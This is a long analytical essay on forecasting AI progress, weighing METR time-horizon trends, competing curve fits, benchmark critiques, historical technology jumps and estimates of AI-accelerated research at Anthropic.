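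Progress has been faster than METR originally forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in early 2025. Reaching 40 hours takes 5.3 doublings, which at the forecast rate of one every seven months would have taken until early 2028. Models got there in under two years, doubling every 3.6 months, or 3.3 times a year, which is within METR's range of one to four. METR had also warned that fitting the trend only to models from 2024 and 2025 would make the forecast date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier.

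### Forecasters who bent the line

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted what the longest time horizon of any model would be at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. Cotra thought progress might have sped up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so one more doubling in the remaining ten months would reach Cotra's median.

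That measurement was very uncertain, so Cotra also looked at the individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. AI agents had also completed projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. By March, Cotra's guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

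This example gives the straight-line view only qualified support. Cotra's first forecast was too low, but extending the long-run line would have given an even lower one. A forecaster who had relied more on the recent, steeper line would have done better. If the working week that METR reported in November is a fair comparison, Cotra's revised forecast may have been too high.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had made the opposite mistake a year earlier. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably strong arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025. Companies were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and time horizons might have reached eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a time horizon of a little over two hours. Horizons had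 been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress was faster than before but there was no leap. The trend line predicted this better than a plausible account of what was happening inside the companies.

Forecasters in other fields have expected trends to level off too soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* has a chart of solar power forecasts from the International Energy Agency's yearly World Energy Outlook. Year after year, the agency expected growth in new installations to level off, but it continued at about the same rate. The agency has a partial defence, since it presents its scenarios as the results of particular policies rather than as predictions. The United Nations made a similar mistake about countries with falling birth rates. It repeatedly projected that the decline would slow, but the rates kept falling as before.

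In both cases the forecasters were right that the trend couldn't continue forever, since a birth rate can't fall below zero and a country needs only so much electricity. But they kept predicting that it would level off just after the latest data. Alexander also cites a Wharton team that fitted a sigmoid to METR's graph in early 2026, and the next AI model landed above the curve.

Alexander presents these cases as a hall of fame of mistaken sigmoids, so they can't show how often forecasts of a plateau fail. The same post includes a trend that did stop. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine to about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and has stayed there because nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster. Extending that trend would have given the wrong forecast. A fair test would need someone to choose the trends before knowing how they turned out.

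### How long an unexplained trend should last

The best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can work out roughly when cases will peak. Alexander thinks forecasters understand some of the causes of AI progress, such as the cost of data centres, but not why scaling laws work or whether they might stop. He recommends Lindy's law to people who don't trust any detailed model. This rule of thumb says that a process will continue for about as long as it already has.

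He illustrates it with a geyser. A visitor who reads on a sign that it last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect another eruption in the next hour, because that would mean they had arrived at an extraordinarily unusual moment. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

To put a number on this, suppose a trend has lasted a years and will last T years in total. If we are looking at it at a random moment in its life, the fraction that has already passed, a/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next s years if T is less than a + s, which means that a/T is greater than a/(a + s). The chance of that is

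1 − a/(a + s) = s/(a + s).

For the second geyser, where a is ten minutes and s is an hour, this gives 60/70, or 86%. Alexander dates the current AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is therefore 2/9, or 22%, and the chance that it lasts at least seven more years is one half.

The 22% chance that the trend ends within two years depends on the exact form of the rule. Alexander describes seven more years as both the average and the median, but under this formula it is only the median. The average is infinite, because a few trends would last an extremely long time. A version in which the average is seven years squares the chance of survival to (7/9)², or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that the trend ends within two years. Someone who knows nothing about AI has no obvious reason to prefer either version.

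The starting date matters even more. Alexander notes that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary and that rapid improvement goes back at least to GPT-1, which he dates to 2017. But under the rule, the count starts at a trend's last change, and the doubling time seems to have changed since then.

| When the current trend began | Age in years | Chance of a change within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, with GPT-1 | 9 | 18% |
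| 2019, the usual start of the scaling era | 7 | 22% |
| 2024, when time horizons began doubling faster | 2 | 50% |
| October 2025, when progress at Anthropic sped up | 1 | 67% |

It is still unclear whether the 2024 change was real. Becker suspects it came partly from the choice of tasks or from luck, since the line had only about 20 useful data points. If he is right, the earlier starting dates are better. If the change was real, Lindy's law gives little reason to expect the present pace to last long.

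A change in the trend can also be a speedup, however. The apparent changes in 2024 and 2025 both made progress faster, which would not have reassured anyone worried about where the trend was heading. The 22%, or even 67%, is the chance of a change in either direction, so the chance of a slowdown must be lower.

The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People write about AI now because its progress has become spectacular, and a trend might be especially spectacular shortly before the money or electricity behind it runs out. People also know more about AI than the visitor knows about the geyser. They know that the trend has needed rapidly growing amounts of computation, which somebody has to pay for. Lindy's law leaves out such facts, so it is a reasonable fallback for someone who has no model of the trend, but a weak argument against a forecast based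 on one.

Still, the trend wouldn't have to last very long to matter. Going from week-long tasks (40 hours) to year-long ones (2,000 hours) takes 5.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is about 3.3 years, and a trend that began in 2019 has a 68% chance of lasting that long under Alexander's formula. At 3.6 months per doubling, it is only about 1.7 years, so even a trend that began in 2024, which is likely to end sooner under the formula, has a 54% chance of lasting long enough.

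Cotra doubts that year-long tasks are the right milestone, because AI systems might be able to carry out very large software projects well before their measured time horizons reach a year. An hour-long bug fix can be impossible to divide usefully, but a year of software work usually consists of pieces that each take a few weeks. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a project while others did the pieces, and together they could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months, but it could work for a large class of software projects.

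## The case against relying on the graphs

Someone who expects AI to handle year-long projects within a few years assumes that the trend on METR's graph will continue and that METR's test tasks are a fair sample of real work. Critics doubt both. Some also question whether a time horizon measures a definite amount of ability, and whether anyone should trust a trend without knowing what causes it.

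### Other curves fit the same points

Ge and colleagues, the Wharton team whose sigmoid Alexander counts among the mistaken ones, argued in February 2026 that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025. It also seemed to fit better than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes compared with about 18.

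But METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of one doubling counts the same for a very early model as for a recent one. This favours a different curve.

| | Measured horizon | Predicted horizon | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 2 seconds | 1 minute | 0.9 | 24 |
| Recent model | 2 hours | 2.5 hours | 900 | 0.1 |

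If a curve's errors are measured in minutes, the early model hardly affects the fit, even though the prediction for it is thirty times too high. The best curve is then the one closest to the latest few models, whose horizons had been rising by fairly similar numbers of minutes. If errors are measured in doublings, the early models count as much as the recent ones, and a steady exponential fits better.

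Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the errors in this way isn't fair. Measuring them in doublings seems better, because the uncertainty in a time horizon is roughly proportional to its size. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, runs from less than half the estimate to more than five times it. Even with intervals that wide, an error by a factor of thirty matters, whereas half an hour on a two-hour horizon is trivial.

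A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, which the forecast put at 6 June 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, which came out shortly before and after that date. These imply a ceiling between about three hours and three hours 40 minutes. In the same month as the paper, METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, but raising the ceiling by the same percentage still gives less than six hours.

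Ge and colleagues also offered a more elaborate model, in which a time horizon is the product of two kinds of ability:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r),

where b is the ability of the base model, r is what reasoning training adds (zero for models without it), and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted numbers. Both b and r follow sigmoids. The inflection point for base ability came out at 21 November 2024, and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. This model gives nearly the same forecasts as METR's line until about July 2026 and then levels off.

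It allowed more growth, but still too little. By June 2026 both sigmoids had reached at least half their final height, so each part of the product could at most double from then on, and the horizon could at most quadruple. If the horizon was one hour in early 2025 and doubled every seven months, it was a little under five hours in June 2026, so its ceiling was below 20 hours. By November, models could reportedly finish tasks of about 40 hours.

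The idea behind the model can still be right. Ge and colleagues think that exponential progress in AI may consist of separate breakthroughs, each of which grows quickly and then runs out. They prove that a product of several sigmoids grows exponentially at first and stops after the last inflection point. With three technologies, growth starts like e³ˣ, then slows to roughly e²ˣ and eˣ as they level off in turn. On a logarithmic graph, the line would bend downwards in stages before going flat, unless new technologies arrived. METR's line has bent upwards so far. Anyone who extends it is assuming that more breakthroughs will come, and Ge and colleagues say we need knowledge of the field to judge whether they will. They presented the plateau as a plausible alternative and did not claim to rule out the exponential.

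Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable curves to METR's revised data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) also found that these assumptions affect the results more as AI models solve more of the tasks. A good fit to past horizons is therefore weak evidence for any particular future trend, including an exponential one.

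### Hours, doublings and index points

METR's graph and the ECI show much the same progress on different scales. With an ordinary vertical axis, METR's graph curves steeply upwards, while the ECI rises in a nearly straight line, so people could easily conclude from one that AI is taking off, or from the other that it is improving steadily. But the two formulas have the same form. METR's depends on β · (log h − log t) and the ECI's on α · (C − D), so capability C plays the role of log h. If C rises by the same amount every year, h grows exponentially.

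Neither scale has a natural unit. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the time horizon rose from about five hours to 12. That gain of about seven hours was larger than the total gain from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it was only 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.2 between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Nobody has shown that every doubling is an equal step in ability, although doublings seem a more sensible measure than hours. The spacing of ECI scores likewise depends on the shape of curve its designers assumed.

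This makes it hard to say whether AI ability as such is speeding up. A time horizon that doubles every four months is accelerating if measured in hours, but moving at a constant speed if measured in doublings. Questions about particular tasks are easier, because whether a model can do 40 hours' work doesn't depend on the scale. But a forecaster still has to choose a scale on which to draw a straight line. Time horizons went from about one hour in February 2025 to five in November. A straight line through those two points predicts about 10 hours a year later if drawn in hours, and about 43 if drawn in doublings. The reported figure was around 40, so even this loose comparison clearly favours doublings.

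A time horizon is also supposed to mean something in human terms. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian examine this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They use item response theory, a method from exams that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability from the same set of answers. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, while Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape of that relationship.

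The line is fairly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A model with a 15-minute horizon may therefore be only slightly better than one with a four-minute horizon. The new curve also predicted results on held-out tasks, and it did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures the researchers tried.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the results matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and better than their own corrected horizons did. So METR's graph may be a good record of general ability at these tasks, even where the number of minutes is wrong.

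Critics see no reason to expect the line to stay straight as tasks get longer. If difficulty again stops rising much with task length at some point beyond a day of human work, time horizons could increase sharply with little real improvement in the models. Horizons could also stall while models kept getting better, if difficulty starts rising faster with length.

METR's scale has already changed once, when METR revised its tasks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the results of seven models on the original and revised tasks. One doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39), so eightfold growth on the old scale would be about twelvefold on the new one. Seven models are too few to settle the exact figure, and Costa estimates that detecting a difference of 10% would take about 31.

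A model's estimated time horizon can depend on a handful of tasks. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded nearly 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed all six samples in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them from cybersecurity contests, which lowered the whole fitted curve.

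The growth rate is more robust, as the November reanalysis by ErnestScribbler showed. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that most people fail can look shorter than it is. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47% but barely changed the doubling time. Even a 47% increase is only a little more than half a doubling, or about four months of progress at the seven-month rate.

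### Work that is hard to score

A program can score most of METR's tasks, so companies can use similar tasks for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that AI progress recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the test is too poorly designed to be a guide to AI progress in general. METR found similar growth rates in other fields, but Witkin replies, in a comment at Transformer, which published the essay, that the other tests have the same faults. Many of the human completion times are guesses, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models intensively for all of these tests. If that's true, the agreement between the tests is much weaker evidence than it looks. Witkin's criticism doesn't show that progress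 on realistic work is slow, because showing that would require measuring it.

METR has noticed the difference in its own evaluations. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before (METR, 2026). But on a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

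In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require more judgement. In one, models design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers grade the designs. In another, models score philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people.

Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the test designs useful. METR's own grading puts newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can pass METR's bar without anyone wanting to use it. The press account gives a better idea of what models can contribute now, but METR's grades suggest that judgement is improving too. Matt Putz of METR expects trends for work like this to remain difficult to establish, and two grades a year apart are too few for a trend line.

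OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how well its agents did on real work. When staff gave them research tasks in October that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models.

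*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with the horizons that the benchmarks imply. METR had not measured horizons for all of the models, so Naam estimated them from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario was further off, with ratios of 111 and 114.

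Naam also compares the companies' figures with the estimate for the best model on 1 September, which was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that the companies' internal horizons at 80% success were only about 12 and 9 minutes. But the best model may have come from another company, so part of this gap may be a difference between models. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare each company's figure with an estimate for the same models.

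Naam's figures depend heavily on the 80% success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded at nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon was probably more than two hours, or at least ten times the 80% horizon. In the earlier example with β equal to 1, the 50% horizon was only four times the 80% horizon. Agents therefore seem to fail at many short tasks and succeed at many long ones in OpenAI's daily work. How long a task takes a human is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

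Marcus complained about reliability in May. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* calls 50% success a low bar and notes that METR's graph looks less alarming at 80%. Even the 80% figures are less trustworthy than they appear. METR (2026) explains that it fits both the 50% and 80% horizons with one simple curve, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the curve, which then predicts more failures on easy tasks.

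One objection to Naam's comparison is that some of the tasks people assign at work are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the instructions make no sense. If 15% are impossible, a model must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no model can reach 80%, however capable. METR screens its tasks, so this hardly affects its horizons. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Anthropic has not published comparable figures, which Naam criticises, so the comparison uses little or no data from it.

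Suppose Naam's ratio of 33, or about five doublings, is right anyway. If real work improves as fast as benchmark scores do, it lags them by about a year and a half at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, or about three years at the older one of seven months. That delay is considerable, but it wouldn't reassure many people who fear where the trend leads.

If AI improves more slowly at real work than at METR's tasks, the delay keeps growing, and Naam thinks this is happening. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. But its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, from 23% to 46%. If β were 1, the 50% horizon would have nearly tripled in those seven months, doubling about every four and a half months. A flatter curve, which the internal data suggests, would imply even faster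 growth. Staff may also have started assigning different tasks as the agents improved, so neither calculation gives a reliable growth rate. The evidence that AI is much weaker at real work than at METR's tasks is better than the evidence that it is improving more slowly at real work.

### A line without a mechanism

Marcus also says that people who extend METR's trend line commit the "trillion pound baby" fallacy. A baby may double its weight in its first four months. If it kept doubling at that rate, an eight-pound newborn would weigh a trillion pounds by about age twelve. Nobody predicts this, because everyone knows roughly how children grow.

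Marcus also expects AI to meet limits. Companies may run short of energy or chips, or gain only so much by training models for the tests. Marcus thinks much of the recent progress came from adding tools that run code and check answers, rather than from larger models. Such tools help most in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify the result exactly. If the gains came from these tools, there is less reason to expect similar gains in work that nobody can check so precisely, such as following the plot of a new film.

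This is a good reason to examine what causes the trend in the graph, but the comparison with a baby is limited because we have seen billions of adults and never a full-grown AI. Marcus lists possible limits without saying when any of them will take effect, so a reader could accept the whole list and still expect another ten doublings. People who can't estimate the date could use Lindy's law as one option.

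A forecast based on a mechanism can be more specific. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown by 2027 based on how companies spend their computing power. While reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a company's computation, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes up half, another tenfold increase requires five and a half times as much computation in total. Reinforcement learning then can't grow much faster than the company's whole supply. People should be able to tell by the end of 2027 whether the prediction was right. A mechanism doesn't guarantee a better forecast, as Greenblatt's mistake about 2025 showed.

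Outsiders also lack the data to test most explanations for AI progress. Costa assembled public records on 62 systems up to August 2026 to forecast capabilities. Testing the most obvious explanation, that more training computation produces longer time horizons, requires both figures for the same systems, and only seven systems had both. None of the 35 open models had a METR horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed models, including every one from 2026, had no public estimate of training computation. Seven systems are enough to fit a line, but not to show whether computation, better data or better algorithms produced the gains.

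The measurements also come from very few sources. METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. By a standard measure of concentration, the evidence is as varied as if it came from fewer than two equally large sources. Because METR's results share the same tasks and scoring, they can all be wrong in the same direction, so they aren't independent confirmations. Costa chose the sample for this purpose and doesn't present it as a complete record. Companies' private data may be much better, but the public can't use it to check a forecast.

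Costa doesn't conclude that forecasting AI is impossible. A forecaster should specify what a predicted date refers to, which version of a test the forecast relies on, and how that version relates to earlier ones. The forecaster should also check the method against past results. A narrow range of dates is misleading if it covers the scatter of points around the line but not the chance that the test itself has changed.

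### Which way the objections point

Most of these criticisms are reasons to be less sure of the date, and they allow for faster progress as well as slower.

| Objection | How the line could be too fast | How the line could be too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Other curves fit | The breakthroughs stop coming. | Growth keeps speeding up, as it seems to have done since 2024. |
| There is no natural unit | Very long tasks are harder for AI than the human times suggest. | Very long tasks are hardly harder than day-long ones. |
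| The tasks are unrepresentative | Messy work and judgement lag behind. | Judgement improves faster than expected once companies learn to train for it. |
| Nobody knows the mechanism | Energy, chips or money run short. | AI speeds up research on AI. |

Only the third objection has substantial evidence for one side. The internal data from OpenAI and Google, and METR's own observations of poor judgement, are good reasons to expect AI to take over real projects later than a naive reading of the time horizons implies. Marcus's list of limits also favours slower progress, but it contains no dates. The plateau that Ge and colleagues fitted would have been strong evidence for a slowdown, but the next models exceeded it.

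Measurement problems can also hide rapid progress. METR thought Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the trend but had too few sufficiently hard tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

People who widen their range of dates for dangerous AI should think it less likely in the next year or two if they already expected it by then, and more likely if they didn't. Rejecting METR's graph altogether isn't evidence that progress will be slow. Anyone who rejects it still has to estimate how likely AI is to carry out month-long projects by 2028, and these objections don't justify an estimate close to zero.

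## Why and how often the pace of progress changes

A forecaster who doesn't know what drives a trend can still ask how often other trends have broken. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) collects cases from the history of technology, including building heights and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts measures each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals. It counts only jumps of more than ten years and calls those of at least 100 years large. A jump is "robust" if, in the researchers' judgment, the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand out.

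| Across 38 trends | Jumps of more than 10 years | Jumps of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All jumps | 88, in 20 trends | 39, in 15 trends |
| Robust jumps only | 20, in 16 trends | 14, in 12 trends |

Ten events produced all 14 large, robust jumps, since some events affected more than one measure. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, broke the trend for both passengers and weapons. The other events include the atomic bomb, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and an Egyptian pyramid.

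About a third of the trends (12 of 38) had at least one large, robust jump. But the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and they treat their figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are. The figures are also hard to apply to AI, because the rate per year and the rate per data point give very different results. Large, robust jumps occurred on average about once per thousand years of a trend, and they made up 1.4% of new data points. Ge and colleagues fitted their curves to 15 record-setting models released over nearly seven years. The chance of at least one large jump in such a series is under 1% using the rate per year and nearly one in five using the rate per data point.

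Measuring jumps in years of progress can also make large changes look small when a trend is fast. If time horizons double every seven months, a jump of ten years' progress is about 17 doublings, which would take a model's horizon from one hour to about 145,000 hours, or some 70 years of full-time work. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet did so well that much of the field changed its methods. These results are good evidence against very large jumps in AI, but a much smaller one could still be dangerous.

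Some of the jumps were predictable. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that the first planes, in 1903, could already fly at about the speed of an ocean liner, but only for a few hundred feet. Planes got faster every year, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. They then crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, which would have astonished someone who followed only ships. Grace thinks a forecaster could have predicted the similar jump from intercontinental missiles by noticing that rockets were improving faster than planes, and that a missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all.

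A jump is often the start of faster growth. The highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct, or carry electricity without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. After researchers discovered a new class of ceramics in 1986, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. The airspeed record had been rising by 16 miles per hour each year, but after a single flight in 1956 it rose by 129 miles per hour each year. Recent changes in AI look more like these increases in the rate of progress than like the jump that came with the atomic bomb.

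### Reasoning models and a steeper slope

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up, using four measures: its own ECI, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the WeirdML benchmark. In WeirdML, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

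A curve with more bends can always get closer to the points used to draw it, so Epoch AI judged the curves on later data. The researchers fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date and measured how badly it predicted the results from the next six months. Then they added another result and repeated the process.

The ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit across the three was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. For time horizons, that difference would shorten a doubling time of seven months to between 2.3 and 3.5 months.

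But several curves that keep bending upwards did nearly as well. Two straight lines mean that progress changed pace once and then held steady, while an exponential or hyperbolic curve on the same scale means that it will keep getting faster. A forecaster in early 2024 also couldn't have drawn the second line, because reasoning models didn't exist yet. The test is good evidence that a break happened, but it doesn't help much with predicting the next one.

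It also can't isolate the cause, because companies began using more reinforcement learning and giving models more computation for each answer within the same few months. If the extra reinforcement learning was responsible, as the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* argues, the boost should fade as companies run out of room to increase it.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its later results best. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't been training their models for the restricted conditions WeirdML uses. If so, the faster pace elsewhere depends on what companies choose to train for. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in pace.

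### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reported a further speedup in November 2026, this time at a single company, Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, mainly using Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

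| Basis of METR's estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, making nearly two years of progress in one. The earlier period already included the first reasoning models, so this speedup seems to come on top of much of the acceleration that Epoch AI found. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. All the figures concern well-specified tasks, and METR doesn't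 know how closely they track more general ability.

Part of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Including the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The unreleased models also make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed, which Mowshowitz notes someone could argue from the public models alone.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the current speedup in AI progress. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the speedup, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025. It also found that AI can't yet work alone to make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, so most of the speedup must come from people working with AI.

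Outsiders can't check this reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It took no payment for the work, but acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. The result was at least unexpected. Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and Mowshowitz says that METR's team was surprised too. The public evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but readers have to rely mainly on METR's word that AI caused most of it.

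The cause of a change in pace matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

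If AI doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the researchers' speedup. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

The calculation treats an AI model's capability as depending on the computation used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the software, meaning how much a developer gets out of each unit of computation. Because the two multiply, their doublings add up. Suppose that computation used to contribute c doublings a year and software s. If overall progress is now v times as fast and computation grows as before, software has to make up the difference. It must improve k times as fast as it used to, where

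k = v + (v − 1) · c/s.

When overall progress doubles, v is 2 and k is 2 + c/s. If computation and software used to contribute equally, k is 3, so software must now improve three times as fast. If software contributed two thirds, k is 2.5. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that training computation has grown four to five times a year and software efficiency three to ten times. These rates give a similar k, about 2.6 to 3.5.

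Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, and assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter equally:

pace of software progress = √(labour × computation for experiments).

If computation for experiments follows its previous trend, doubling the pace of progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. This gives Cotra's range of 4 to 9.

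The range would be wider if it covered all of METR's uncertainty. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. They calculate that this puts Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The table shows what this and other speedups would require if computation and software previously contributed equally to progress.

| Overall progress | Software progress | Research labour |
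|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as fast (all developers) | 1.8 times | 3 times |
| 1.7 times (the part due to AI) | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 2.8 times (top of METR's interval) | 4.6 times | 21 times |

Weighting labour and computation equally is also a convenient assumption. Tripling software progress would take about five times the labour if labour counted for two thirds, and 27 times if it counted for one third.

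Cotra then adjusts for the fact that ideas get harder to find. Researchers working faster use up the easy improvements sooner, and each later one takes more work. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. The number of people is still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help just to keep progress at double speed. Cotra guesses that after several months the labour speedup is about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty either way. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Ten times the staff wouldn't have the same effect, because large teams get in one another's way.

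Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the estimate of 10. But self-reports vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list speedups of 1.4 to 2 times from a METR survey of technical workers, and about 4 times from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers were also producing eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Estimates range from 3 to 21, so the match between 10 and 12 doesn't prove much.

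The calculation also can't show that AI caused the speedup, because it assumes this to estimate how much AI must have helped. A reader who finds a tenfold speedup unbelievable has reason to doubt METR's figure, the share of it attributed to AI, or the formula.

### Earlier automation and self-sustaining acceleration

Cotra warns that the speedup could compound, and that a naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who studies how AI feeds back into AI research, assesses two conclusions that people might draw from METR's report. He considers the evidence strong that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than they thought. He considers the evidence only moderate that, once that research is automated, progress will keep getting faster until it produces superintelligence.

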